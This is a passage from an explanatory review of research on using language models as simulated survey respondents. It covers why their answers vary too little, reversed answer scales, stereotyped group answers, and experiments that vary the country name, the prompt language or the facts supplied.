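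To find out where the pattern comes from, Powdthavee ran two experiments on Claude with 2,000 of the respondents. In one, Claude rated each person ten times, once at each income level, with the rest of the profile unchanged. Predicted satisfaction rose by 0.154 points per step, but the normalised spread showed no downward trend. In the other, Powdthavee deleted income from the profiles. The normalised spread still fell by 0.054 per step between the poorest and richest respondents, almost the same as the 0.055 with income included. Gemini and DeepSeek also showed the pattern without income, though more weakly.

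So the pattern must come mostly from the rest of the profile. Poor people differ in whether they have a job and whether their household has recently gone without food or medicine. If a model adjusts its prediction for each of these facts, its answers will vary more among the poor, even if it has learned nothing about how varied poor people's lives are. Ordinary regressions use the same facts, and they reproduced the human pattern about as well as the language models did.

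Powdthavee copied the profiles from real people, so the variety among the poor was already in the input, which limits what the result can show about silicon sampling. A researcher who invents profiles for a country without a survey would have to supply that variety, and this test gives no evidence that a model would add it.

The pattern also differs between countries. In some, satisfaction varies much more among poor people than among rich people, while in others the difference is small. Powdthavee ranked 65 countries by the size of this difference, leaving out Iraq because its data were suspect, and compared the ranking from the human data with the ranking from each model's simulated data. The rank correlations ran from 0.54 to 0.80. They cover only how variation changes with income, so a model with a high correlation may still rank countries wrongly by average satisfaction.

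### Why best guesses vary less than people

Consider eight people who share two profiles.

| Profile | Real answers | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Low income, poor health | 3, 7, 7, 7 | 6 |
| Comfortable income, good health | 5, 9, 9, 9 | 8 |

Nothing in the first profile separates the person who answered 3 from the three who answered 7. A predictor that wants to keep its squared errors as small as possible should guess 6 for all four of them, and 8 for everyone with the second profile. The real answers have a variance (the standard deviation squared) of 4, while the guesses have a variance of 1. The other 3 is variance among people with identical profiles, which the profiles cannot explain. The same split holds for any set of answers:

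variance of real answers = variance of the best predictions + average variance within profiles

In the example, the profiles explain a quarter of the variance, so the standard deviation of the best predictions is half the human one (1 against 2). In general,

standard deviation of best predictions ÷ standard deviation of real answers = √(share of variance explained)

Even a predictor that uses everything the profile reveals therefore gives answers that vary less than real ones. For statistical models that explain 15% to 30% of the variation in life satisfaction, the standard deviation of the predictions is 0.39 to 0.55 times that of the real answers. Five of the language models in Powdthavee's test had ratios of 0.40 to 0.47, so they varied their answers about as much as a competent predictor would, as did the older models in the 64-country benchmark. Powdthavee also fitted ordinary and lasso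 regressions to the real satisfaction answers, and their predictions varied less than those answers too.

Gemini's ratio of 0.76 looks the most realistic but is the hardest to explain. The best possible predictions would vary that much only if the profiles explained about 57% of the variance, nearly twice what the best statistical models have explained using far more facts about each person. Either Gemini's answers depended too strongly on the facts in the profiles, or they contained a lot of random variation. Powdthavee collected only one answer per profile, so we can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

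The prompt also encourages compression. It told the models to answer "as that person would most likely answer it", which literally means the most common answer for each profile. In the example, those answers are 7 and 9. They are right for six of the eight people, but leaving out the less satisfied minority narrows the spread and raises the average to 8, one point above the real one.

### When the narrow spread matters

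Compression of this kind does no harm when estimating one person's answer, or the average of a large group if the guesses are themselves averages. It is a serious fault when measuring the spread of answers. One of the eight people answered 3, but the best predictions are all 6 or 8, so a government that used them to count people in misery would find none.

Powdthavee also counted extreme answers, meaning those of 3 or lower and of 8 or higher. The models broadly identified the income groups where such answers are most common but often got their frequency wrong. Powdthavee suggests using simulations to see where people's answers vary most and where human data are most needed. That seems reasonable if the profiles come from real people, but the simulations would not show how many people need help.

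The arithmetic also accounts only for the loss of variation that a profile leaves unexplained. It does not account for Pataranutaporn and colleagues' finding that older models understated differences between countries. Powdthavee does not report whether the newer models reproduce those differences more accurately.

In principle, a researcher could restore the missing variation by having the model draw answers at random. For the first profile, it would answer 3 a quarter of the time and 7 otherwise. The simulated population would have the right spread and about the right number of people at 3. But the average squared error of predictions for individuals would double, from 3 to 6, because the model would usually give its 3s to the wrong people. So the same set of answers cannot be both the best guess for each person and a realistic picture of the population.

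Random draws also help only if the model's probabilities resemble human ones, and a test on Singaporean survey data was discouraging. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) used GPT-5.4 to simulate 2,012 Singaporean participants in the World Values Survey. They drew 30 sets of answers per person at a fairly high temperature of 1. The 27 questions covered the effects of immigration and whether acts such as theft or divorce can be justified, so the results may not apply to questions about wellbeing.

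One study compared two ways of giving a language model a questionnaire. In slow sampling, which most researchers use, the model gets one question or a small group of questions at a time and starts afresh each time. In fast sampling, it fills in the whole questionnaire at once.

| | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Share of human standard deviation kept | 24% | 23% |
| Average error in the mean, in human standard deviations | 0.40 | 0.37 |
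| Computing time | 335 hours | 50 hours |
| Cost | $604 | $302 |

Fast sampling was much cheaper and no less accurate, but both methods produced answers with only about a quarter of the human spread. On eight of the questions, the simulated answers had a standard deviation of 0.00. Real Singaporeans' answers about benefits fraud average 2.5 on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10, with a standard deviation of 2.2, whereas GPT-5.4 answered 1 almost every time. It came closest to the human spread on homosexuality, where it reproduced about two thirds of it. Lam and colleagues describe the means as moderately faithful, but an error of 0.4 standard deviations in life satisfaction would be about 0.9 points, nearly as large as the biggest advantage any country had over the United States in the 64-country benchmark.

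Simulated populations seem to match real ones more closely when a model gives a probability for every answer option than when it picks one answer per person. *When Synthetic Users Fail* tested both methods with four models, using 16 values questions from the World Values Survey and people from 63 countries. It measured the gap between the simulated and real distributions on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. The gap was 0.23 to 0.38 with single answers, and fell to between 0.04 and 0.05 for three of the models when they gave probabilities. The fourth, a small Llama model, mostly failed to produce usable replies in the probability format. Other ways to restore the spread of responses rely on a sample of human answers.

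### Social types instead of people

Compression also makes facts about people seem to determine their answers more strongly than they do. In the eight-person example, the profile explains 25% of the variance in the real answers but 100% in the best predictions, because everyone with the same profile gets the same number. An analyst with only the predictions would conclude that income and health fully determine a person's satisfaction.

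*Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such distortions across a wide range of subjects, including health, marriage and attitudes. Its benchmark, SSDataBench, compares the output of 15 models with seven real surveys, one from China, one from Britain and the rest from the United States. It covers answers to single questions, links between pairs of variables, predictions from several variables at once, and the order of events in people's lives. When the models had only a few facts about each person, they reduced varied populations to a few social types. Powdthavee summarises the results as showing that answers to single questions varied too little, while links between variables were often stronger than in the human data. Early results suggest that training a model on social science data helps.

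Simulated people's opinions are also too closely related to one another. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared 28 models with a 2024 American survey, using 52 questions about attitudes. Knowing some of a person's opinions made the rest much easier to predict for simulated people than for real Americans.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* measures how much of the variation in survey answers is explained by group membership. In an American survey, people's political views explain about 10% of the variation in their attitudes to gender roles. In the models' answers, they explained 60% to 69%. For confidence in banks, the human figure is about 1.5%, and the highest simulated figure was 67%. Some of this exaggeration comes from giving a single best guess per person, as in the example. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the models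 still exaggerated when they gave probabilities, which could have reflected the variety within each group. The larger models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest one.

The researchers report that simulated answers to the values questions similarly exaggerate the importance of nationality, but that evidence is weaker because they simulated only about 90 people per question, spread over 63 countries. With one or two people in most countries, chance alone can make nationality look important.

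These errors could easily mislead someone deciding which group to help or persuade. The researchers used the simulated answers to pick the group in which a given attitude is most common, then checked each choice against the real data. The simulated gaps between groups were two to four times too large, and the choice was wrong in 50% to 72% of cases.

The demographic lookup that beat the models on the values questions gives each person the most common answer among real people with the same country, age group, sex, education and type of settlement. Where there are too few such people, it uses a broader group. It was exactly right for 39% of people, compared with 17% to 25% for the models' single answers.

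Counting exact matches favours the table, because always giving the most common answer produces the most matches. In the eight-person example, guessing 6 and 8 would match nobody, while guessing 7 and 9 would match six people, even though the average errors are fairly similar (1.5 and 1 points). When the researchers measured distance instead, the gap shrank, but the table still had a lower average error (1.74 scale points) than the best model (1.83).

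*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten American and Canadian surveys and found that the models exaggerated group differences on some topics and understated them on others. The models seldom identified which groups differed most. Giving every group the survey's overall average would have been more accurate than using the models' answers for each group. The models were also less accurate for people with little education, low incomes or no job, and for racial and ethnic minorities. In Singapore, Lam and colleagues found that simulated opinions about immigration were less closely connected to one another than real ones, while simulated moral opinions were slightly more closely connected.

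A researcher therefore can't correct simulated answers by scaling up all the differences between them by the same factor. If a model understates differences between countries and exaggerates those between political groups, scaling up would reduce the first error but increase the second.

### From answers to whole respondents

A simulation can match the distribution of answers to every survey question and still contain no realistic people. Suppose half of a country's respondents rate both their finances and their life at 8, and the other half rate both at 4. A simulation might give half its people an 8 for finances and a 4 for life, and the other half the reverse. The answers to each question would still be half 8s and half 4s, as in the survey, but no real respondent gave either combination.

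Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, developed a measure of this problem in October 2026, the respondent coverage gap. It treats each person's full set of answers as a point and measures the distance between two people as their average difference over all the questions. For every real person, it finds the nearest simulated person. It then takes the distance that 95% of real people fall within, and divides it by the same figure for the distance between each real person and the nearest other real person:

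respondent coverage gap = 95th percentile of distance from real people to the nearest simulated person ÷ 95th percentile of distance from real people to the nearest other real person

If the first distance is 0.30 and the second is 0.25, the ratio is 1.2. A ratio of 1 means the simulated people are as close to the real ones as another human sample would be. Because the measure uses the 95th percentile, it depends on the people who are hardest to match, who tend to have unusual combinations of answers.

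Kumagae and Kaneko tested six models on 100 questions from each of two surveys, the American part of the World Values Survey and a survey about the 2024 US election. They gave a model only a few facts, such as that the respondent was a woman in her thirties, and had it create 100 people who fitted the description. A narrow spread of answers cannot be defended here as the model's best guess, because the task was to create 100 different people, and 100 copies of the most typical one would fail it.

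The models were compared with two statistical baselines fitted to the human answers. One draws the answer to each question independently, at the rates found in the survey. The other, a Gaussian copula, also reproduces the correlation between the answers to each pair of questions.

| | World Values Survey, US | US election survey |
|---|---|---|
| A separate human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
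| Independent draws | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| The same models, with each question's distribution corrected | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |

All six models did worse than the independent draws, which ignore any connection between answers. The comparison is a little unfair, because the baselines used the answers of the same people they had to match. Adjusting the simulated answers to match the human distribution on each question (last row) removes much of that advantage. The models then did better than the independent draws, so their answers contain some information about which opinions go together, but they still did worse than the copula.

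On the World Values Survey, the simulated people from Llama 3.3 70B were close to some typical real people, but others had no simulated counterpart. On the election survey, Qwen3.5-9B produced many people who were unlike anyone in the human sample. The usual checks would have missed both problems. Kumagae and Kaneko also tried a published score that compares the correlations between questions across groups. The independent draws scored 0.994, almost the same as a second human sample (0.995).

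Simulating more people per group lowered the ratio only slowly. With 10,000 simulated people per group instead of 100, the three models tested at that size still had ratios of 1.09 to 1.13 on the World Values Survey. Stronger models, more reasoning and a full record of each simulated person's earlier answers usually lowered the ratio. In a few cases it fell to just below that of the independent draws, but no setting did better than the copula.

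All the respondents lived in the United States, and the questions were mostly about values and politics. Nobody has applied the measure to a wellbeing questionnaire or to a country with little text online. The result is still a reason for caution in research on the components of wellbeing, because unusual combinations are often the informative ones, such as people in poor health who are very satisfied with their lives.

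Even a realistic simulated population might not predict how people would respond to a change. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three models simulate an experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. They scored the simulated answers on how closely they resembled the human answers and on how well they predicted the treatment's effect. The two scores were only weakly related, and choosing the model or prompt with the most realistic answers sometimes made the predicted effects less accurate.

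## Experiments that change the country name, the answer scale or the facts supplied

Comparing simulated answers with survey data shows where they go wrong, but usually not why. To find the cause, a researcher can change one part of the prompt, keep the rest the same and see how the answers change. Wang did this in 2026 with 43 runs and 34.6 million attempted answers. The human data came from the eleventh round of the European Social Survey, which covers 30 countries. The 42 questions covered life satisfaction and happiness, as well as health, safety, household income, trust, religion, immigration and politics.

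The two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, are small and date from 2024. The 7B and 8B are their sizes in billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Most of the experiments used Qwen, and all the prompts were in English.

### What the country name adds

For each question, Wang calculated the correlation between the simulated and real averages of the 30 countries. The table gives the median correlation over the 42 questions.

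| Facts in the profile | Median between-country correlation |
|---|---|
| Age and gender | −0.03 |
| Country | 0.52 |
| Age, gender and country | 0.52 |
| Full profile of 20 facts | 0.44 |

A result near zero is expected for the first row, because age and gender barely predict whether someone lives in Norway or Bulgaria. The country name accounted for nearly all of the performance, and it worked equally well with no other facts supplied. The full profile, which included education, work, household income and political views, did slightly worse.

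Wang also added the other facts in groups to a profile that already had age, gender and country. No group consistently improved the results. Political views lowered the correlation, and so did the group containing education, work and income. Household income alone accounted for almost all of that group's drop. The survey records which tenth of their own country's income distribution a person falls in, so the income fact contains little information about differences between countries. That explains why it didn't help, but a model that used it sensibly should not have become less accurate.

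In another run, Wang shuffled the 30 country names so that every respondent's profile gave the wrong one. A Finn's profile might now begin with "I live in Portugal", with everything else unchanged. If the model had been ignoring the name, a wrong one would have done no more harm than leaving it out. On the 29 questions without a reversed scale, the median correlation with the respondents' real countries was 0.56 with the right name, 0.40 with no name and 0.34 with a wrong one. The drop from no name to a wrong name is small, and its margin of error only just excludes zero, but it suggests that the model was responding to the particular country named.

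The wrong country name did little to make the answers match the named country, though. Scoring the same answers against the countries named in the prompts raised the correlation by only about 0.01. The rest of the profile still contained clues to the real country. A simple program that Wang trained to guess the country from profiles without the name was right 29% of the time, compared with 3% by chance, mostly because qualifications, family situations and kinds of work differ between countries. This also explains how profiles with no country name could produce a correlation of 0.40.

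Leaving out the country can also show what a model answers by default. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, tried this with four much larger models (GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). The models rated how acceptable behaviors such as flirting, laughing or reading a newspaper are in various situations. More than 25,000 people in 90 societies had already rated the same 150 combinations of behavior and situation.

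When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closer to their own ratings for the United States than to those for any other society. For the fourth, the United States came second. But the default ratings were not especially close to those of real Americans, who ranked between 4th and 24th in closeness among the 90 societies. The models' ratings for the United States differed from what Americans said, so researchers who test for Western bias only by comparing default answers with real American ones could miss it.

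### Which end of the scale is the good one

Wang's simulations ranked countries well on some questions and roughly in reverse on others. The correlation between simulated and actual country averages was 0.82 for trust in the police but −0.82 for whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, which means the model tended to give more tolerant countries less tolerant averages.

The answer scale probably caused the error. On the second question, 1 means "agree strongly" and 5 means "disagree strongly", so a higher number means less tolerance. People taking the survey see a card with these labels, but Wang's prompt gave only the range, "1-5". A model that treated 5 as the most tolerant answer would give Sweden a high number and reverse the ranking, even if it correctly rated Sweden as tolerant. Thirteen of the 42 questions have a reversed scale like this, including 10 of the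 11 on which the model's ranking was negatively correlated with the real one.

To test the explanation, Wang ran 22 of the questions with and without the country name, and with and without labels for the two ends of the scale. When the prompt gave only numbers, adding the country name improved the ranking on ordinary questions and worsened it on reversed ones. When the prompt also labelled the ends of the scale, the country name improved the ranking on every ordinary question and on 8 of the 10 reversed questions in the main comparison. Llama gave a similar result. The model evidently had some usable information about the countries, but applied it backwards on reversed questions when the labels were missing.

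The European Social Survey's questions on life satisfaction and happiness avoid the problem of reversed scales because they run from 0 to 10 and higher is better. Subjective wellbeing was among the topics on which Wang's simulations ranked countries best, although Wang's category also includes satisfaction with the government, the economy and public services. The questions on health and feelings about household income, which both matter a great deal to wellbeing, have reversed scales, where higher is worse, and the model ranked countries backwards on both.

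Some surveys also number the happiness answers in reverse. The prompt printed in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) labels all four points, from 1 for "very happy" to 4 for "not at all happy". If a researcher shortened it to "How happy are you? Scale: 1-4", a model might treat 4 as the happiest answer, and the happiest countries would then appear to be the least happy.

A single accuracy figure can easily hide backwards rankings. When Wang pooled the country averages for all 42 questions, the correlation between real and simulated answers was 0.82, even though about a quarter of the rankings were backwards. Questions on a 0–10 scale have higher averages than questions on a 1–4 scale in both sets of answers. These differences dominate the calculation, so the correlation would stay high even if the model had no information about any country.

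All four models still underestimated the differences between societies when Eriksson and colleagues replaced their original scale, which ran from −2.5 to 2.5, with one from 0 to 100. The same happened in a separate test that asked directly how appropriate each behaviour was, instead of asking for a prediction of the average answer. With country labels, a model can rank countries correctly, but the gaps between them may still be far too small.

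### Individuals, and a baseline without a model

The country name did not help the models distinguish people in the same country. With the full profile, the median correlation between real and simulated answers within a country was at most 0.028 for either model. Qwen's correlation was highest on the life satisfaction and happiness questions, but still only about 0.14.

Wang also fitted a regression to the real answers using age, gender, years of education, household income and position on the political left-right scale. Its median correlation with people's answers was 0.21 across the 42 questions, and for half the questions it was between 0.15 and 0.26. The comparison of 0.14 with 0.21 is only rough, because the regression had the advantage of being fitted to the answers it predicted and Wang gives no separate figure for life satisfaction. Still, it shows that demographic facts contain information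 that the model did not use.

Some of the failure was due to randomness. When Wang repeated one run, 95% of the simulated variation between people in the same country did not recur. Such noise lowers a correlation, and averaging the answers from many runs would remove it. If the noise was similar across questions, the average within-country correlation would rise from 0.027 to roughly 0.027 ÷ √0.05, or 0.12, still well below the regression. Labelling the ends of the scale also raised the median correlation from 0.010 to 0.079 on the 22 questions in that experiment.

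Accurate country averages did not indicate accuracy about individuals. Switzerland's simulated averages over the 42 questions correlated with its real ones at 0.91, and Israel's at 0.75. Among individuals within each country, the average correlation was 0.014 for Switzerland and 0.077 for Israel. Both were poor, though Israel's was the highest of all 30 countries.

Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, tested a model with and without a profile of each respondent. They used 31 World Values Survey questions and real American respondents. Each profile gave eight facts about the person, including age, education, income, religion and ethnicity. The table shows how often the model picked the respondent's exact answer.

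| | No profile | Eight facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 27.3% | – |
| Llama 2 13B | 37.0% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 39.1% | 39.8% |

The models did better than random guessing, but they did about as well when given no information about the person. Most of their success must have come from picking answers that are common among Americans in general. The largest changes tended to occur in small groups, where a few people can affect the figure a lot.

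These results come from small models with mainly demographic profiles, and larger models may use personal details better. When Powdthavee changed only the income in the profiles given to Claude Sonnet 5, the model's predictions of life satisfaction changed too. In the 64-country benchmark, the profiles given to larger models also included many attitudes and hardships. Wang's conclusion that personal details don't revise the model's assumption about a country is well supported for Qwen 2.5 7B, but it needs retesting on current models and outside Europe.

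Even for ranking countries, Wang used a simpler alternative to a language model, predicting each country's average from the averages of the other countries in its region.

| | Median between-country correlation | Typical error on a 0–10 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, full profile | 0.44 | 1.8 points |
| Average of regional neighbours | 0.55 | 0.6 points |
| Regional average adjusted for GDP per head | 0.62 | 0.5 points |

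Wang reports the errors as a share of each question's scale, and the table converts them to points. The regional average was closer to the real levels on 41 of the 42 questions. Its advantage in ranking countries was much smaller, and was almost zero compared with the 0.52 that Qwen reached with only the country name. Calculating the average requires survey data from neighbouring countries.

### Knowing a people and knowing their reputation

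Stereotyping means answering from assumptions about a group, which makes its members look alike and groups look more different than they are. Wang's results fit only the first part of that description. The model seemed to attach one expectation to each country's name and hardly adjust it for the person, but the simulated country averages were too similar. With the full profile, they had only 28% of the real spread.

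The assumption may also be correct, but a correct average doesn't show where it came from. A model could give Finns a high average for life satisfaction because it learned from many Finns' descriptions of their own lives, or only from headlines that call Finland the happiest country in the world. Widely shared reputations can also be wrong. Wang cites a study of 49 cultures in which people largely agreed about what various nationalities were like, but their views did not match the average personality traits measured in those populations.

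Wang suspects that the model reproduced what people say publicly about a country. This would explain why the model did well on trust in institutions, which journalists and academics often write about, and badly on how safe people feel walking home after dark. The guess is reasonable, but Wang made it after seeing the results, and the safety question also had a reversed scale.

A better test needs a subject on which common belief and survey answers disagree. Loneliness is one, because people often associate it with old age, while many surveys find that young adults are lonelier. In *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?*, Li, Rettinger and Beyer (2026) used a 2022 survey of France, Italy, Poland and Sweden that scores loneliness from 3 to 9. They had three models answer as someone aged 18 to 34 or as someone aged 65 or over. Separately, they asked the models to estimate the distribution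 of scores in each age group. The table gives the older group's average score minus the younger group's, so a positive number means that the older group is lonelier.

| | France | Italy | Poland | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | −1.00 | −0.89 | −1.10 | −1.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, answering as a person | −0.23 | 0.65 | 0.39 | −0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, estimating the group | −0.95 | −0.85 | −0.59 | −0.69 |
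| Mistral Small 4, answering as a person | 0.93 | 1.23 | 1.37 | 0.03 |
| Mistral Small 4, estimating the group | −0.08 | 0.05 | −0.14 | −0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, answering as a person | −0.93 | −0.86 | −0.63 | −0.74 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, estimating the group | −0.37 | −0.31 | −0.41 | −0.23 |

Terra's estimates for France and Italy were almost exactly right, so it had learned the correct pattern, perhaps from published results of this same survey. But when it answered as an older Italian or Pole, it reported more loneliness than when it answered as a young one. Mistral made the same mistake to a greater degree. In both models, the error came mainly from the simulated older people, who were too lonely by about 0.6 to 2 points, while the younger ones were roughly right.

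A stereotype about lonely old people would produce this mistake, although Li and colleagues say their experiment can't prove that it did. DeepSeek didn't make the mistake when it answered as a person, but it understated loneliness in both age groups. Terra's answers also depended heavily on the prompt. Three ways of introducing the same task gave age gaps from −1.70 to 0.90 in Sweden. In a small check in France, reversing the order of the answer options changed which age group was lonelier, so sensitivity to the answer format isn't limited to small models from 2024.

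The text that models learn from gives some reason to expect outsiders' assumptions in their answers. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, point out that online text rarely states who wrote it. A blind woman writing about immigration probably won't mention that she is blind, and when the words "blind person" appear, the writer may well be sighted. A model asked to answer as a blind person will therefore draw partly on what sighted people write about blind people.

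The study compared answers from four 2023 models with texts by 3,200 Americans, covering 16 groups defined by traits such as race, gender, age and disability. Some participants wrote about themselves, and others wrote as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers tested which set of texts the models' answers resembled more. For the question of what it is like to belong to a group in America today, they made 24 comparisons per group, using six measures of similarity for each model. The answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the members' own texts in 23 comparisons for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. In one answer about immigration, GPT-4, responding as a person with impaired vision, focused on being unable to see the crowds at the border.

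The effect was weaker or absent for several other groups, and it did not appear when the models judged whether a message was offensive. The models' answers were also less varied than people's for nearly every group and measure. Raising the temperature didn't solve this, because GPT-4 began to produce nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

Giving the model a name common among black Americans, such as Darnell Pierre, instead of the label "Black man" usually moved its answers closer to what black participants wrote about themselves. The researchers' explanation is that names often appear next to things their owners wrote, while labels mostly appear in text about a group. If country names work like those labels, the prompt "I live in Ghana" could lead the model to draw on a good deal of writing by people who have never lived there. Nobody has tested this for life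 satisfaction, and the American results can't show how strong the effect would be.

### Prompts in the local language

The language of a prompt might work the same way as a country name. Poles write most Polish text, so a prompt in Polish could make a model draw more on what Poles write and less on what foreigners write about them. Prompting in Polish would also make the comparison with the survey fairer, since Poles answered the questionnaire in Polish.

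Eriksson and colleagues tested the survey's own translations of 30 of their situations in 16 societies. All four models became somewhat more accurate, with the average correlation across societies rising by 0.04 to 0.12. Correlations had been low with English prompts, between 0.23 and 0.33 for the full set of situations. The predicted differences between societies also moved closer to their real size but remained too small in every model.

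Larger differences are useful only if they match real ones. To check this, the researchers combined four societies with four languages, so that a model might answer about one society in another's language. In two of the four models, the extra variation from using other languages matched the real differences better than the English answers did.

People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire differently, but none of the four models reproduced the difference, whether prompted in English or Arabic. The language of a prompt can indicate a country only when few other countries use that language, so it offers little help in distinguishing the many countries that share Arabic, Spanish, French or English.

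The gains Jian and colleagues found on values questions were also uneven. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), which compares models' answers with those of Chinese and American participants, suggests that prompting a model in the matching language helps it simulate a nationality on World Values Survey questions. All this evidence concerns norms and values. Results for life satisfaction could differ, since people in different countries may talk about contentment differently even when they feel much the same.

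### Supplying facts to the model

Pataranutaporn and colleagues, who created the 64-country benchmark, used a more direct method, adding new information to the prompt. They did this first to test their idea that the models' errors reflect how people write about a good life.

Real facts are hard to use for such a test because they are already in a model's training data, so the researchers made some up. They had another model, OpenAI's o3, write fake research papers reporting that people who listen to unicorn voices are more satisfied with life and that people with a dinosaur companion are less satisfied, each by 0.3 standard deviations. They put the papers in the prompt, followed by a real person's profile with one strange fact added.

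The added fact was one of seven. In the earlier version of the study, Pataranutaporn and colleagues list the five between the unicorn and the dinosaur: receiving messages from mythical beings, hearing fairies' whispers, sensing legendary creatures' secrets, befriending creatures that talk in riddles, and having a pet dragon. The fake papers never mentioned these five, so they should have had no effect on predicted satisfaction if the models used only what the papers reported. Three other sets of invented facts, about things like laughing cars and clothes made of moondust, worked the same way.

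For GPT and Gemma, predicted satisfaction changed smoothly from one end of the series to the other, including for the five facts that the papers hadn't covered. Llama's predictions followed a weaker and less regular version of this pattern. Claude's moved slightly in the same direction, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The pattern reversed when the papers reported the opposite effects and disappeared when they were about unrelated inventions.

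So the models extend a reported effect to similar things. Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that the models follow associations between words and don't really understand the concepts, but the experiment can't distinguish word association from understanding. A pet dragon resembles a dinosaur companion in meaning as well as in wording. A person who believed the fake papers might also guess that the dragon would be bad for you, which isn't obviously a mistake. A better test would use phrases with similar wording but different meanings, such as "owning a dinosaur" and "owning a picture of a dinosaur".

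The link to the benchmark's errors is also indirect, because the experiment shows what models do with a few papers in a prompt, while the excessive weight on education presumably arose during training. Consistent with the researchers' explanation, Claude spread the invented effects least and, in the earlier version of the study, was the only model that did not exaggerate the benefits of education. But Claude shared several of the other errors, and four models are too few to establish much.

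In the second experiment, the researchers tried to correct Claude's overestimates for Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe. In one sentence added to the prompt, they told Claude that sub-Saharan African countries tend to report lower average life satisfaction than many other regions. They compared Claude's predictions with and without the sentence for 1,000 people in each of 14 countries: the four African ones, five in Latin America, and Canada, Germany, Japan, Myanmar and the United States.

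With the sentence, Claude placed all four African countries clearly below the United States, and its errors there fell substantially, though its predictions were still too high. The errors also changed in Latin America and in the other five countries, which the sentence did not name. Claude also seemed to weigh personal facts such as income and health differently.

Some of this spillover is understandable, since saying that one region is lower than others implies that the others are higher. It is still a problem for anyone who wants to correct one country's figures without changing the others. The experiment had no control sentence, such as a true statement about African geography, so some of the changes may have come simply from drawing attention to regions.

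Claude applied a regional difference to individual predictions once the prompt stated it, so an inability to do this did not cause the original error. Either Claude had not learned that satisfaction was lower in these countries, or it had learned this but the profiles did not lead it to use the information. A shortage of text from poor countries would explain the first possibility but not necessarily the second. Asking Claude to estimate Ethiopia's average directly, as Li and colleagues did with loneliness, would help distinguish the two.

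The correction also depends on already knowing the right answer. The researchers could write their sentence because the World Values Survey had interviewed people in those four countries. The unicorn experiment suggests that a false sentence might have changed the predictions just as easily.

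## Choices between lives, and questions about needs and ideals

Satisfaction scores don't show what people would give up for a longer life or an easier job. One way to find out is to describe two lives and ask people which they would prefer. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) put nearly 30,000 such choices to a sample of Americans and to GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's leading model. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. This is among the most favourable results for synthetic respondents on any question about wellbeing.

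### Two life stories and a choice

Governments have to put a value on longer life when they set speed limits or pollution standards. Luttmer (2024) explains in *Living Large or Long?* that economists usually estimate this value from what people accept in return for very small risks of death, such as extra pay for dangerous jobs. But people judge tiny risks badly, and those who take dangerous jobs may value safety differently from others. Asking people to choose between two complete lives avoids both problems.

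A research assistant finished writing 28 life stories, half about women and half about men, by early November 2022, before language models were in wide use. Each story runs to a few paragraphs and covers work, family, friends, hobbies and death. To show the style, the researchers print an example that is not one of the 28, about a woman from Knoxville who tours playing folk music with her brothers, collects cowboy boots, never marries and dies of meningitis.

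The researchers then varied five features of the stories at random:

- **Age at death**, from 60 to 90.
- **Household income**, from two thirds to four thirds of a typical figure for the person's occupation.
- **Year of death**, from 2000 to 2019, which together with the age determines the year of birth.
- **Hardship at work**, such as stress or irregular hours. A quarter of the pairs had a sentence about it in one of the two stories.
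- **Good health** before any final illness, added in the same way.

Both people in a pair were the same sex, and their typical incomes differed by at most a factor of five. This produced 21,270 different pairs. Because the features were random, the researchers could measure how an extra ten years of life affects a story's popularity, separately from the story's other features.

The researchers recruited the human respondents in March and April 2025 through Prolific, a website that recruits paid survey participants. Each person saw six pairs and answered the question "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" Many returned for a second round of six, which included one pair they had already seen. The researchers removed people who rushed or failed checks for AI use, which left 2,907 people and 29,748 choices. They weighted the remaining respondents to resemble American adults in age, gender,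 race, education and income.

GPT-5.4 received the same pairs, one at a time. The prompt described the model as an adult American, repeated most of the instructions given to human participants, and asked for the letter A or B. It gave no other facts about the respondent, so the model represented Americans in general. The researchers ran the experiment once with the model answering immediately and once with it doing a moderate amount of reasoning first.

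### How a model can beat another person

The table shows how well different sources predicted a person's choice. People chose the two options about equally often, so the correlation equals the share of matching choices minus the share of mismatches.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation | Matching choices |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 0.22 | 61% |
| GPT-5.4, immediate answer | 0.33 | 66% |
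| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 0.36 | 68% |
| The same person, four weeks later | 0.49 | 74% |

A model can match a person's choice more often than another person does, even with no information about that person, by always giving the more popular answer. Suppose 70% of people prefer life A and 30% prefer life B. A model that always answers A matches a randomly chosen person 70% of the time. A second randomly chosen person matches the first only 58% of the time, because there is a 49% chance that both prefer A (0.7 × 0.7) and a 9% chance that both prefer B (0.3 × 0.3).

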